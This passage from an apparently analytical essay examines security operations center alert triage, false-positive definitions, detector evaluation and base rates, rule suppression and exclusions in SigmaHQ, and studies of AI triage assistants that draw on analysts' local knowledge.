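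The network alerts also failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks. The owners of the stolen accounts noticed two of these, and other people or tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators, revealed the other two. Yang and colleagues had only the network alerts, not those from software on individual machines, so the SOC's tools as a whole may have missed fewer attacks. The center is also unusually open to outside connections, so the proportions might be quite different at a bank.

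### Skill or guesswork

The six cases from the European SOC are more useful for assessing how well an analyst judges a single alert, which the count at Illinois does not show. Moosmann and colleagues chose alerts that were weeks old and gave the analysts their usual tools and access, but did not let them consult coworkers or use AI.

| Alert | What had happened | Intended verdict | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
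|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | The company's scanner was running on schedule | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Outbound connections | A firewall rule allowed developers this traffic | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | The company's defenses blocked the connection | Attack | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | A load balancer sent them | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on the WiFi | The network was unstable | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
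| Suspicious PowerShell script | Security software quarantined the file | Attack | 10 | 4 |

Overall, 83 percent of the verdicts were correct, but Moosmann and colleagues accepted only 39 percent of the explanations that accompanied those correct verdicts. (That figure rests on 22 accepted explanations, although the last column adds up to 23, a small discrepancy in their own tables.)

The analysts recognized 19 of 24 attacks and 41 of 48 harmless alerts, so they could tell the two apart. This may reflect a tacit skill, but they didn't necessarily need local knowledge to do it. The control server alert was named "Suspected Botnet", meaning a network of hijacked computers, and some analysts copied that name as their explanation. Security software had already labeled the script as a virus. A newcomer who trusted these labels could have got both attacks right.

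The analysts may instead have guessed well. Most alerts in their daily work are harmless, so "harmless" is a sensible guess when nothing stands out, and it was the right answer in most of these cases. If the load balancer's traffic counts as an attack, as the researchers' footnote implies, the analysts' overall score falls to 75 percent, and they recognized only 22 of 36 attacks, or 61 percent. They would still have beaten the 50 percent score from always answering "harmless", but they would look much weaker at recognizing attacks, which is the most important part of the job.

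The low score for explanations may partly reflect how the researchers marked them. For the developers' traffic, the only accepted answer was "developer test". A reviewer who had only the written description of the case rejected it as too vague, but a reviewer with inside information from the SOC accepted it and prevailed. Judging the explanation also took local knowledge. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", naming a common version of Linux. This wasn't strictly wrong, but the SOC scrutinizes software downloads further, and this traffic was harmless only because of the developers' firewall rule. An analyst who dismisses the alert because it looks like a download will wrongly dismiss a similar alert from a machine that the rule doesn't cover.

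Experience did not predict good explanations. One of the weakest sets of explanations came from someone with more than ten years in IT, although nobody in the group had been a SOC analyst for more than three years. The three best performers had worked in different areas of IT, but they all compared several parts of the log and checked them against the asset database. That looks more like skill at finding written local knowledge than tacit knowledge. Chance alone can't account for the verdicts, but a mixture of software labels, reasonable guesses and looked-up facts could. Six cases are too few to show that tacit knowledge added anything.

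Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found only one earlier experiment similar to theirs. Four analysts each judged ten alerts and together got 36 of 40 right. The experimenters attributed three of the four errors to differences between the experiment and the analysts' usual setup. If they were right, testing analysts outside their usual setup can understate their ability.

### What counts as a false positive

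Alahmadi and colleagues want to distinguish benign triggers from false positives, because "false positive" suggests a faulty tool even when the tool did what its makers intended. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, but Moosmann and colleagues do not. This inconsistent terminology may explain why the SOC staff whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed did not consider false positives a major problem, when other analysts constantly complain about them. The two groups may have been using different names for the same kind of alerts.

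Two laboratories could test the same AI triage tool on the same alerts and report very different error rates if they define false positives differently. At the supercomputing center, at least 49 percent of the sorted alerts were false positives if benign triggers count. If they don't count, the share was between zero and 24 percent, because only the alerts that nobody could explain could have been false positives.

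Yang and colleagues have a practical reason for giving benign triggers their own category in the labeled examples used to train detectors. Benign triggers look like attacks, so a detector that learns to treat them as malicious will produce more unnecessary alerts. Labeling them as ordinary harmless traffic may instead teach the detector to ignore the signs of an attack.

There is also a case for the broader definition. A useless alert takes the same few minutes of an analyst's time whatever its cause, and a vendor could defend almost any useless alert by pointing out that the activity matched the rule. It is also unclear what counts as a correct match. The sale of a folding table matched the words in the database rule, but nobody had sent a database command. That alert is a benign trigger if the rule is only meant to detect the words, and a false positive if it is meant to detect the attack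 they usually indicate. The outdated Java versions are a different case, because the company has accepted a real weakness that an intruder could still exploit.

Authorized attacks cause similar trouble. Outside companies that the center had allowed to probe its defenses set off 2.7 million alerts, which Yang and colleagues classified as benign triggers. In the European SOC, one of the best-performing analysts attributed the suspicious script to such a test, but the intended verdict was a true positive.

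It would help to score separately whether the event the rule was written to catch happened and whether the organization needed to respond. An outsider can often judge the first from the logs, but the second depends on what the organization has permitted and which risks it has accepted.

### Attacks that look like routine

Knowing what is normal helps analysts dismiss alerts quickly, but it may also lead them to dismiss an attack that looks normal. In seven of the 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing center, the intruder used an existing user account. The center's researchers log in from all over the world, so an intruder with a stolen password can look like a researcher working abroad. Marcus would have been suspicious of an overseas login because his company had no business overseas.

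Analysts can also come to see frequent failed attacks as routine. About a month before the break-in at the database server, the address behind it had scanned at least 175 of the center's machines over five days. The scans set off five alerts, which apparently attracted no attention. Scans made up about 97 percent of the attempts that the center blocked, so five more alerts were easy to overlook. Earlier intruders had avoided detection by scanning extremely slowly or by leaving malicious software inactive for a while.

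Analysts sometimes accept this risk knowingly. Some told Goodall and colleagues that they had removed many detection rules. They knew they were probably missing real attacks, but they had no other way to keep up. One survey respondent ignored every attack on Microsoft software because no Microsoft software was allowed on the internet-facing part of the network. That is reasonable unless someone connects a Windows machine there without permission. Likewise, a SOC that hides all alerts triggered by its own vulnerability scanner will also hide those triggered by an intruder who takes control of the scanner.

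The load balancer example shows how analysts can explain away a real attack, though none of these studies measured how often they do. Many of the analysts who called its traffic harmless pointed to its regularity, but regular traffic can still come from a machine that should never send it.

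## Detectors tested in the laboratory and adjusted at each site

Researchers and vendors usually test intrusion detectors on traffic that doesn't come from the networks where they will be used. Computer security therefore faced the problem of laboratory testing long before today's AI developers did. In the first large comparison, in 1998 and 1999, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test detectors developed with DARPA funding.

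### The simulated air base

Real traffic would have exposed private messages and details of real intrusions, so Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic for a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie and planted attacks in it. Developers received seven weeks of training data and a list of the attacks in it to adjust their detectors, then ran the detectors on new data. The laboratory plotted the percentage of attacks each detector caught against its false alarms. This graph, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows how many more false alarms a detector produces as its developer makes it sensitive enough to catch more attacks.

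Because the laboratory had planted the attacks, it knew which ones each detector missed. A SOC rarely finds that out. Other researchers could also run their own detectors on the same data and compare the results.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), questioned how well those results applied to real networks. False alarms come entirely from the harmless background traffic, and the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would set off as many as real traffic does. The laboratory said its traffic resembled samples from Air Force bases, but as far as McHugh could tell, the resemblance was in the text of emails and how often people used certain programs. Real networks also carry a lot of garbage. Badly written software can produce sudden floods of data that look exactly like an attempt to overwhelm a machine. Nothing in the public record indicated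 that Eyrie's traffic included any of this.

Eyrie also had suspiciously little traffic. McHugh checked four days of the training data and found average rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500 kilobits per second. If false alarms increase in proportion to traffic, a detector whose false alarms seemed tolerable at Eyrie could produce many times as many at a real base.

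The attacks raised similar doubts. The data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine but only 64 scans and other probes, which were by far the most common kind of attack in practice. The overall percentage of attacks caught at Eyrie was therefore a poor guide to the percentage a detector would catch elsewhere. Most of the attacks also targeted a few machines. A developer who noticed this in the training data could have cut false alarms by telling the detector to ignore all the others, but that adjustment would have been specific to Eyrie, a site that did not exist. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, though it seemed to be within the rules.

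McHugh also doubted that everyone agreed on what an attack was. Computers probe one another for legitimate reasons, and a detector cannot observe intent. The evaluators could have set a threshold above which probing counted as an attack, but there was no indication that they and the developers had agreed on one.

None of this proves that the scores were misleading. McHugh relied on published documents, concentrated on the 1998 test and accepted that a fuller account of the laboratory's procedures might answer some of the objections. McHugh wrote "Perhaps and perhaps not" about whether the artificial setting mattered, and left it to the experimenters to show that it didn't. McHugh also argued that a detector's training can be applied to a real network only if the training data represent real conditions or every site supplies accurate training data of its own, and thought the second might be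 impossible.

### Good results, few users

Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine-learning detectors did well in studies but almost nobody used them in operation. They focused mainly on anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its examples than at finding things it has no examples of. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has to find new attacks after learning mostly from normal traffic, which varies enormously from hour to hour and between networks. Errors also matter more in detecting attacks than in recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

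Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and a useful report. A detector may correctly report that a machine has started sharing files with strangers, but some organizations allow this and others forbid it. The detector would have to account for the local policy, much of which may be vague or unwritten. Researchers also had very little data to test on. Many still used the DARPA data, which was by then more than a decade old and, in Sommer and Paxson's view, unsuitable for new studies.

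Researchers now have more access to working SOCs. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), for example, uses alerts and incident reports from two of a commercial SOC's largest customers to compare rules that helped detect incidents with rules that mostly produced noise. Real data avoids the artificial traffic McHugh complained about, but outsiders usually can't get it to repeat the study, whereas anyone could download Eyrie. AI benchmarks involve much the same choice between realism and repeatability.

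The use of machine learning for detection itself had changed less by the early 2020s. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organizations who wrote or managed detection rules. They report that the industry still relied mainly on such rules, had adopted little machine learning, and that no interviewee suggested replacing rules with it, although they quote a senior analyst who wanted detection to move toward statistical models and AI. The interviews ended in March 2022, before chatbots became common at work. One way AI has come in since is the triage assistant that Banstola and colleagues built inside a SOC. It helps analysts with alerts that other tools have already raised, so it does not have to decide what is abnormal in a whole network's traffic.

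### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Even a detector that works as well in the field as it did in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this with a standard result in probability, Bayes' theorem. The share of alarms that are real is

(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

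where b is the base rate, the fraction of all events that are malicious; d is the detection rate, the fraction of malicious events that set off an alarm; and f is the false alarm rate, the fraction of harmless events that set one off. A false alarm here is any alarm without an intrusion, so it may be a benign trigger.

Suppose a network has a million events a day and 20 of them are malicious. The detector catches all 20 and raises an alarm for 0.1 percent of the harmless events. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2 percent of the roughly 1,020 alarms analysts receive are real. A laboratory could still truthfully say that this detector caught every attack and correctly ignored 99.9 percent of harmless events.

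The next table repeats the calculation for lower false alarm rates, and for a detector that misses six of the 20 malicious events.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms if it catches all 20 | Real alarms if it catches 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |

Missing nearly a third of the malicious events has only a modest effect on what the analysts receive. A team that wants a more useful queue has good reason to start by cutting false alarms, which has a very large effect.

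Axelsson took these quantities from an imaginary site with a few dozen workstations and about two intrusions a day, each of which left traces in ten log records. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. SOCs have kept working with much worse ratios. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, successful attacks caused only 0.01 percent of the classified alerts. Analysts can cope partly because one cause can set off thousands of alerts, which they can dismiss together once they know the cause.

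Two of the formula's three inputs depend on the site where the detector runs. A laboratory can estimate the detection rate by staging attacks, if they resemble the ones intruders will use. But the base rate depends on who attacks a particular organization and how often. The false alarm rate depends on how much of that organization's ordinary activity looks like an attack, which McHugh thought the Eyrie data failed to establish.

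Local staff can lower the false alarm rate by hiding alerts whose cause they know. Suppose the analysts in the example discover that a backup program causes 900 of the 1,000 daily false alarms, and they hide everything that matches it. The share of alerts that are real rises from 2 to 17 percent. If two of the 20 malicious events also match and are hidden, the share still rises to 15 percent. Analysts who judge the change by their queue will see a great improvement in both cases, and they won't be able to tell from the queue that they lost two events in the second.

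### From the staging queue to permanent suppression

The first corporation in the 2014 fieldwork had a routine for making such adjustments. A new source of events first went into the SOC's Staging Channel, where a senior analyst usually worked out how to investigate its alerts and roughly how many of them were real. The analyst might ask the engineers to add information to the alert or narrow the rule. Once the alerts were "actionable," meaning that an analyst could do something useful with them, the source moved to the Main Channel, where junior analysts worked. Sundaramurthy and colleagues note that the SOC cared more about whether alerts were actionable than about accuracy, since everyone knew that no sensor was accurate enough.

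Whether a team can act on an alert depends on the site. An alert about a suspicious laptop is much more useful to a team that can find the owner than to one that can't. A vendor can measure a rule's accuracy on test data, but only the security operations center can judge whether its analysts could follow up on the alerts.

After a rule reached the Main Channel, analysts continued to judge it one event at a time. An event arrived with the label "queued." The analyst who took it added a name, so that nobody else would work on it, and then chose one of these labels:

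| Label | What the analyst had concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Added to List | Suspicious, but inconclusive | The address usually went on a watch list |
| Added to Case | Part of a new or existing case | The analyst recorded the details in the case |
| Content Modification Requested | A false positive that a better rule could avoid | Engineers received a request to change the rule |
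| Content Addition Requested | The SOC needed another rule | Engineers received a request to write one |
| Suppression Requested | A false positive | Events from that address or machine disappeared from the queue for a few hours |
| Events of Interest | More than three minutes' work | The co-pilot took over |
| No Filter Possible | None of the above | The analyst moved on |

Adding an exception to a rule hides one kind of activity, possibly on every machine in the company. Suppressing a machine hid any event connected with it, including the activity of an intruder who took it over before the suppression ran out.

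The SOC limited this risk by making longer suppressions harder to get. The co-pilot could hide a machine for longer than the first analyst could, and permanent suppression required a senior analyst to confirm the entry. But when a short suppression ended, the same harmless alert came back, possibly to someone on the next shift who had to work out the explanation again.

Staging didn't catch every bad rule. Senior analysts had a separate label, "Anomaly," for a rule change that flooded the Main Channel with alerts nobody could act on. They used "No Filter Possible" for a false positive they couldn't filter out, similar to the folding-table orders at another SOC that looked like database attacks.

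### How security providers change their rules

Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, tracked changes to the detection rules at a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks. NCC Group's *Ruling the rules* identifies the company as Fox-IT. The company used commercial rules from two vendors and rules its own staff wrote. The researchers examined 130,000 rules, 62 million alerts from nine years and the 150,000 incidents that analysts investigated as a result.

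The company tested many of its own rules before putting them into use, and 26 percent of those tested were never used. Commercial rules went into use immediately, on the assumption that the vendors had checked them. The benefit of testing was hard to establish. Among the tested rules, those that later produced only true positives had typically spent 16 days in testing, compared with 11 for the others, but most rules that produced only true positives had skipped testing.

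False alarms were a major reason for changing a rule. Among the company's own rules, those involved in at least one false positive incident had an average of 1.74 changes to the parts that affect detection, compared with 0.88 for those involved only in true positives. In a sample of 50 changes to the company's rules, 36 percent made a rule more specific and 10 percent made it more general, compared with 30 and 24 percent in a sample from one commercial rule set. These samples are small, but they fit the idea that people who work near the analysts mostly hear about rules that fire too often.

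The company's own rules made up about 3 percent of all rules but contributed to 27 percent of the true positive incidents. On average, 74 percent of the incidents involving one of these rules were true positives, compared with 68 and 65 percent for the two vendors' rules. Local knowledge may explain part of this, because the staff wrote rules for threats relevant to their clients and heard quickly from the SOC when one misfired. But they also concentrated on serious threats that the vendors neglected, which might have produced better results at any site.

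The percentages should be treated with some caution. Vermeer and colleagues say they counted every incident as a true positive unless analysts had labeled it "False positive" or "Undetermined," so even a "Not interesting" incident would qualify. Yet their total of 69,471 true positives is far below what that definition would give. Their data also did not record which commercial rules analysts had suppressed by hand. Suppression was the main way staff could adapt those rules to local conditions, because they never edited them.

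The later interviews for *Alert Alchemy* help explain why local changes tend toward fewer alerts. All 17 professionals judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response and would have had to deal with the consequences. Vermeer and colleagues found almost no process for learning from missed attacks.

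At one provider, developers tested new rules on the live traffic of several of the biggest customers. If a rule raised no alerts, they concluded it was probably well written and put it into use. The test helped prevent floods of alerts, and waiting for a rare attack would have been impractical. But a rule with a mistake that kept it from ever detecting anything would also have raised no alerts. Only a staged attack, as at Eyrie, would have exposed the mistake.

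The same provider had learned from experience to worry about floods of alerts. A vendor had decided to treat any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing method, as malicious because attackers can exploit it. Many companies still used it legitimately. When the provider put the new rule into its live system, one employee recalled, "it broke everything." The vendor was right that SMB1 was dangerous, but it evidently did not know how many of the provider's customers still depended on it.

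A SOC can't easily fix a commercial rule like this, because the vendor's next update will overwrite any local edit. Its only other option is to turn the rule off and lose the real attacks it would have caught. Two of the nine organizations avoided the problem by writing a separate set of fewer than 100 rules with each client. Small sets are easier to keep up to date. Of the seven organizations that wrote rules for particular environments, five removed old rules when a client no longer needed them. Others kept old rules in case an attacker used an old method. The most common request for improvement, from six of the 17 interviewees, was better documentation of rules, including what colleagues had changed.

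### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

An analyst who knows why an alert is harmless can also have an exclusion written into the rule. One rule in SigmaHQ, a public collection, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, as an intruder might do to turn off its defenses. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender security software also delete and restore these tasks. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for accounts that belong to machines rather than people, with a comment explaining the reason. The rule includes no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

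*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks such decisions over time. Practitioners from many organizations contribute to SigmaHQ's rules, and SigmaHQ keeps every version. The researchers examined 8,234 changes to the detection logic of 2,355 rules over nine years. Their program counted a change as a new exclusion if the rule gained exceptions, or more items in an existing exception, but nothing new to detect. It counted the reverse as a withdrawal.

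Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The researchers estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added, allowing for those too recent to have a three-year history. Maintainers made about half of their removals within six months of adding the exclusion and three-quarters within a year.

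An exclusion can last for years because it is still correct. For example, it should stay if Defender still deletes and restores its tasks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suspect that exclusions also last because analysts review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review. Adding an exclusion is also easy, but removing it safely requires finding out why it was added and whether anything still depends on it. The early removals fit this explanation, but they would also occur if maintainers noticed and corrected recent mistakes.

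The study looked for signs that maintainers reviewed the riskiest exclusions first. It compared exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection for an attack technique with exclusions on rules that had backups. Exclusions lasted about equally long in both groups. This is weak evidence that maintainers ignored the difference, because only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup and only eight of those had gone away.

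Some exclusions are much easier to abuse than others. An intruder needs special privileges to put a file in a protected system folder, but if a rule ignores any program with a certain name, the intruder can just use that name. Among 5,336 exclusions based on file names or locations, an intruder without special privileges could match 64 percent. About 12 percent were also broad, covering whole folders or patterns instead of a single file. Anyone can read these rules, so an intruder can look up what they ignore. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no evidence that one had done so, but they cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a working company network.

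One person checked a sample of the program's decisions and confirmed 48 of the 58 new exclusions that could be judged, so the true number is probably nearer 1,360 than 1,642. The checker couldn't decide from the text alone on 27 of the 120 changes in the whole sample. Other errors would make exclusions seem shorter-lived than they are. For example, the program could mistake the removal of one exclusion for the removal of another in the same rule.

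A bigger limitation is that SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many places, whereas an analyst in a security operations center adjusts rules for one. Exclusions inside a company might last less time than SigmaHQ's, because staff know when a program is no longer in use, or longer, because the person who added the exclusion has left. Companies rarely publish their rules, so nobody has comparable figures.

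An exclusion in the public collection may be right for the company that asked for it, but it can create a blind spot for others. Everyone who downloads the rule also gets the exclusion, including companies that have never used the excluded program.

One rule with this problem raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's data. The rule had gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force in April 2026. Maintainers had rewritten the other three slightly. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the Program Files folders, where Windows keeps most installed software. A comment tells users to replace this exclusion with the exact applications that need it at their site. The maintainers knew that the exclusion was too broad and that only local staff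 could narrow it, but it was still there in April 2026. Any company that had not followed the advice would receive no alert from this rule if an intruder with administrator privileges ran ransomware from one of those folders.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving exclusions a review date. The few-hour suppressions at the first corporation worked similarly, since an analyst had to renew them or let the alerts return. But after three years, the analyst who sees the alert again may not know why a former colleague hid it. A review date is much more useful if the exclusion also records the reason, as the Defender exclusion does, so that someone can check whether the reason still applies.

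## Whether local knowledge can be written down and moved

A short comment in the SigmaHQ collection explains why one rule ignores Defender upgrades, so later analysts don't have to work it out again. If analysts could write down everything they know about their organization this way, a laboratory could ask for a copy and build it into a test of an AI system. Management scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether people can write down tacit knowledge.

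### Two views of conversion

Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, described how organizations create knowledge through a "continuous dialogue" between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, the kind that people can state. The dialogue has four patterns. In socialization, a new analyst picks up a senior colleague's habits by working alongside them. In externalization, one of them puts a habit into words or a diagram. In combination, the team merges that note with others, perhaps in a playbook of written steps for handling one type of incident. In internalization, a reader follows the steps until they become habit. The reader can then pass the habit on in person, which starts the process again. According to Cho, Happa and Creese (2020), in *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers*, Nonaka also accepted that some tacit knowledge cannot be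 codified.

Critics who follow Polanyi more closely reject the idea of conversion. Tsoukas, in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argues that management scholars have mistaken tacit knowledge for knowledge that nobody has made explicit yet. People absorbed in skilled work rely on tacit knowledge without attending to it. If something obstructs the work, they can describe part of what they were doing, but never all of it. Tsoukas writes, in a passage quoted in *to know is to do* (2018), that tacit knowledge is "only displayed, manifested, in what we do."

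Another critic, Gourlay, argues that simpler explanations fit Nonaka's evidence and that the model leaves out inherently tacit knowledge. Nonaka and von Krogh later defended conversion in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* and placed tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum.

The two sides may disagree more about theory than about practice. Both can accept that a written account helps somebody, but Tsoukas would deny that a reader who follows it has the same knowledge as the writer. A laboratory could test how well the account works in practice without settling the theoretical dispute. It could give the account to a newcomer or an AI system and compare their verdicts with those of local analysts, including on cases the writer did not anticipate.

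### Procedures on paper

Cho and colleagues tried to diagram the tacit part of incident response. They interviewed ten analysts, most of them experienced, from six UK organizations and walked them through three imaginary incidents: an attack flooding a grocery chain's systems with traffic, malware at a power plant, and ransomware spreading through a hospital. They turned the answers into process diagrams, which show tasks as boxes and decisions as branching points.

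In the diagrams, analysts identify which people and machines the incident affects while they look for its root cause. They then ask whether the team has seen something like it before and whether its tools can handle it. If not, they call in outside suppliers. They rarely contact the chief information security officer before checking the facts, unless critical assets are at risk.

Little of this is specific to one organization. Cho and colleagues found that the steps largely matched popular guidelines, such as NIST's guide to incident handling. The diagrams include questions about which assets are critical, what the team has seen before and what its tools can handle, but they leave out the answers, which contain the local knowledge.

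The interviews also captured only what people said they would do. In the grocery scenario, a few participants indicated that some of their answers differed from what they should do, and the researchers chose not to ask why. Cho and colleagues cite a study by Leprohon and Patel, who questioned emergency telephone nurses immediately after their calls. The nurses mostly acted appropriately but often explained their actions inaccurately, so a diagram based on such explanations could be clear but wrong. The European analysts similarly judged alerts correctly without being able to say why.

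Many SOCs already write procedures down in playbooks. More than half of the participants agreed that most analysts outgrow them within months of joining a team. One considered playbooks rather obsolete, because a team can only write one for a threat that someone has already seen. Another thought written material helped analysts who had just moved to a new team, since they could look up which logs were available and how to get them. Knowledge bases were hard to maintain, especially in large teams. Contractors and analysts at several sites could edit the same one, which led to duplicates and lost information when nobody was responsible for it.

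*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) also reports that playbooks go out of date or cover only generic cases, but it cites Cho and colleagues for this, so that finding is not independent evidence. It adds that some outsourced SOCs have playbooks so rigid that analysts do little more than follow an algorithm for each type of alert.

Kersten and colleagues wrote a different kind of procedure, which lists what analysts should find out and leaves the verdict to them. An experienced analyst at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven worked through ten alerts and recorded all the information they used. Two more senior experts tried the resulting process on other alerts and suggested changes until all three agreed. The final process had 13 steps, such as checking how often the same alert had appeared before, what kind of machine it concerned and whether the attack had succeeded.

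The researchers then gave ten junior analysts 80 alerts each. Five had learned the process and five had not. An expert had supplied verdicts for a quarter of the alerts, and the analysts agreed with them at these rates:

| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth passing up | 89% | 66% |
| Alerts not worth passing up | 95% | 95% |
| All scored alerts | 92% | 82% |

Beginners do seem to have learned part of an expert's method from a written procedure. But the groups were tiny, and two of the five analysts without the procedure made 11 of their group's 18 errors. The group with the procedure also had extra training. The expert who set the correct verdicts seems to have drafted the procedure too, so the trained analysts may have partly learned to agree with that person.

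An analyst at another site could follow the same 13 steps, but would need that site's alert history and policies to complete them.

Kersten and colleagues also found misleading local knowledge. One analyst dismissed a botnet's control traffic because it contained only ten packets, well below a threshold of 50. The researchers later learned that this threshold applied to a different attack, in which an intruder repeatedly guesses passwords. Some analysts also expected any alert based on JA3, a fingerprint of encrypted connections, to be a false alarm, because earlier ones had been. One analyst who followed the process said "JA3 is never interesting for us" but still correctly classified the alert as worth escalating. A laboratory that asked these analysts what they knew about their network might have recorded both rules of thumb as facts.

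### An assistant that followed its analysts' habits

Analysts at the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months had a practical reason to write their habits down, because they could edit the AI assistant's standing instructions. These set the order in which the assistant consulted tools, when it abandoned a line of inquiry and how it laid out its report. Some analysts liked to check every outside address first. Others started with the internal machine and skipped the address checks if the traffic had an innocent explanation, such as a software update.

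Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They kept at least some of its draft text on 98 tickets, a reuse rate of more than 90 percent, but agreed with its verdict on only 72 and kept its recommendation on 74.

The assistant was often more cautious than the analysts. It rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a machine that isn't otherwise open to the internet. Intruders use these tunnels to control hijacked machines, but they are not unusual at a university where students run their own devices. Banstola and colleagues describe this as a base rate that the analysts knew from memory and that none of the assistant's tools could look up.

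Anyone could have written down that tunnels usually belong to students, so in Collins's scheme this is relational knowledge. It is harder to say how far to rely on it. If the instructions had included it, the assistant might have dismissed an intruder's tunnel as well. Nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts, so they may have been making the same mistake.

On another ticket, an analyst told the assistant that nothing in the university's internet domain was malicious. This fits Tsoukas's account fairly well, because the analyst put some background knowledge into words, though incompletely, when something obstructed the work. The analyst's statement would be unsafe as a strict rule, because an intruder can take over a university machine. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and supplied this kind of local context on only three.

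The assistant called seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst called "harmless." The assistant was clearly wrong on one. Five of the others depended on how much an outside address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had matched. In four of those five, the analysts closed the tickets as harmless because the firewall had already dropped the traffic. The European SOC's reference answer for a blocked contact with an attacker's server, however, was "attack." The cases were not identical, but a laboratory would need to know how each site treats blocked traffic before marking either answer wrong.

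Analysts used more of the assistant's draft when they had written its instructions themselves. The next table gives the median similarity between the draft and the final report. Even a report an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50 percent, because it described the same incident.

| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 70% |
| Researchers' revised default | 15 | 94% |
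| Analyst's own | 55 | 98% |

The analysts may mainly have taught the assistant how they liked a report to look, rather than how they investigate. The researchers' revision changed only the report's layout, yet drafts written under it scored nearly as high as those in the last row.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time. Nobody had timed the work before, so the baseline is the analysts' own estimates. With the assistant, one analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes and had estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so they may understate the saving. But use was voluntary, and analysts may have chosen tickets they expected the assistant to handle well.

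Banstola and colleagues did not publish the assistant's instructions, which contain what the university's analysts wrote down, because an intruder could use them to find the SOC's blind spots. The instructions reveal which sources the SOC checks, what evidence it considers sufficient and where its coverage ends. Removing the sensitive details would have left a system that no longer resembled the one in the study. The researchers do not yet know how easily the assistant could be adapted for another SOC.

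### Queries from a company's own analysts

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the six months two students spent with a multinational company's SOC. The researchers organized the fieldwork around Nonaka's four patterns. The students learned the work from analysts, wrote down its steps and difficulties, built AI tools based on what they had written, and watched whether analysts made the tools part of their routine.

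One of the students' tools wrote queries to search the company's logs. The company's security vendor had released an AI tool for the same purpose, but it could not access important company logs and could only produce queries like those in online documentation. The first version of the students' tool had much the same problem. It relied on examples from the vendor's website and one example the students had written, and it often filled in generic or invented values.

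The students then added a separate box where analysts could paste the logs for an alert, and asked analysts for examples from their own investigations. The tool stored the examples and retrieved the most relevant ones for each new request. The busy analysts were slow to contribute until the SOC's director became involved and they were told to contribute. Afterward they used the tool more and found it less disruptive. Hahn and colleagues did not measure whether the tool's queries were more accurate, and they can't separate the effects of the local examples and the new box.

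This is weaker support for Nonaka than it may seem. Writing queries was already part of the analysts' job, so the tool mostly gathered explicit knowledge that had been scattered among them. Nonaka calls this combination, and it doesn't show whether people can put tacit knowledge into words. The researchers had also adopted Nonaka's model as their framework, so they were likely to describe what they saw in its terms.

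Two other tools ran into obstacles that had little to do with tacit knowledge. A tool for tracing the root cause of an incident needed past reports as examples, but the company rarely wrote formal reports except after severe incidents. The other looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the vendor's platform. It needed automatic access to internal systems, but the company's AI governance team never approved that access, so analysts had to supply the data by hand.

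At both the university and the company, the people who built the tools had months of access to the analysts. Their results are evidence that some local knowledge can be transferred to an AI system inside the organization it came from. A laboratory would usually lack both the time and the access.

### Skills that transfer

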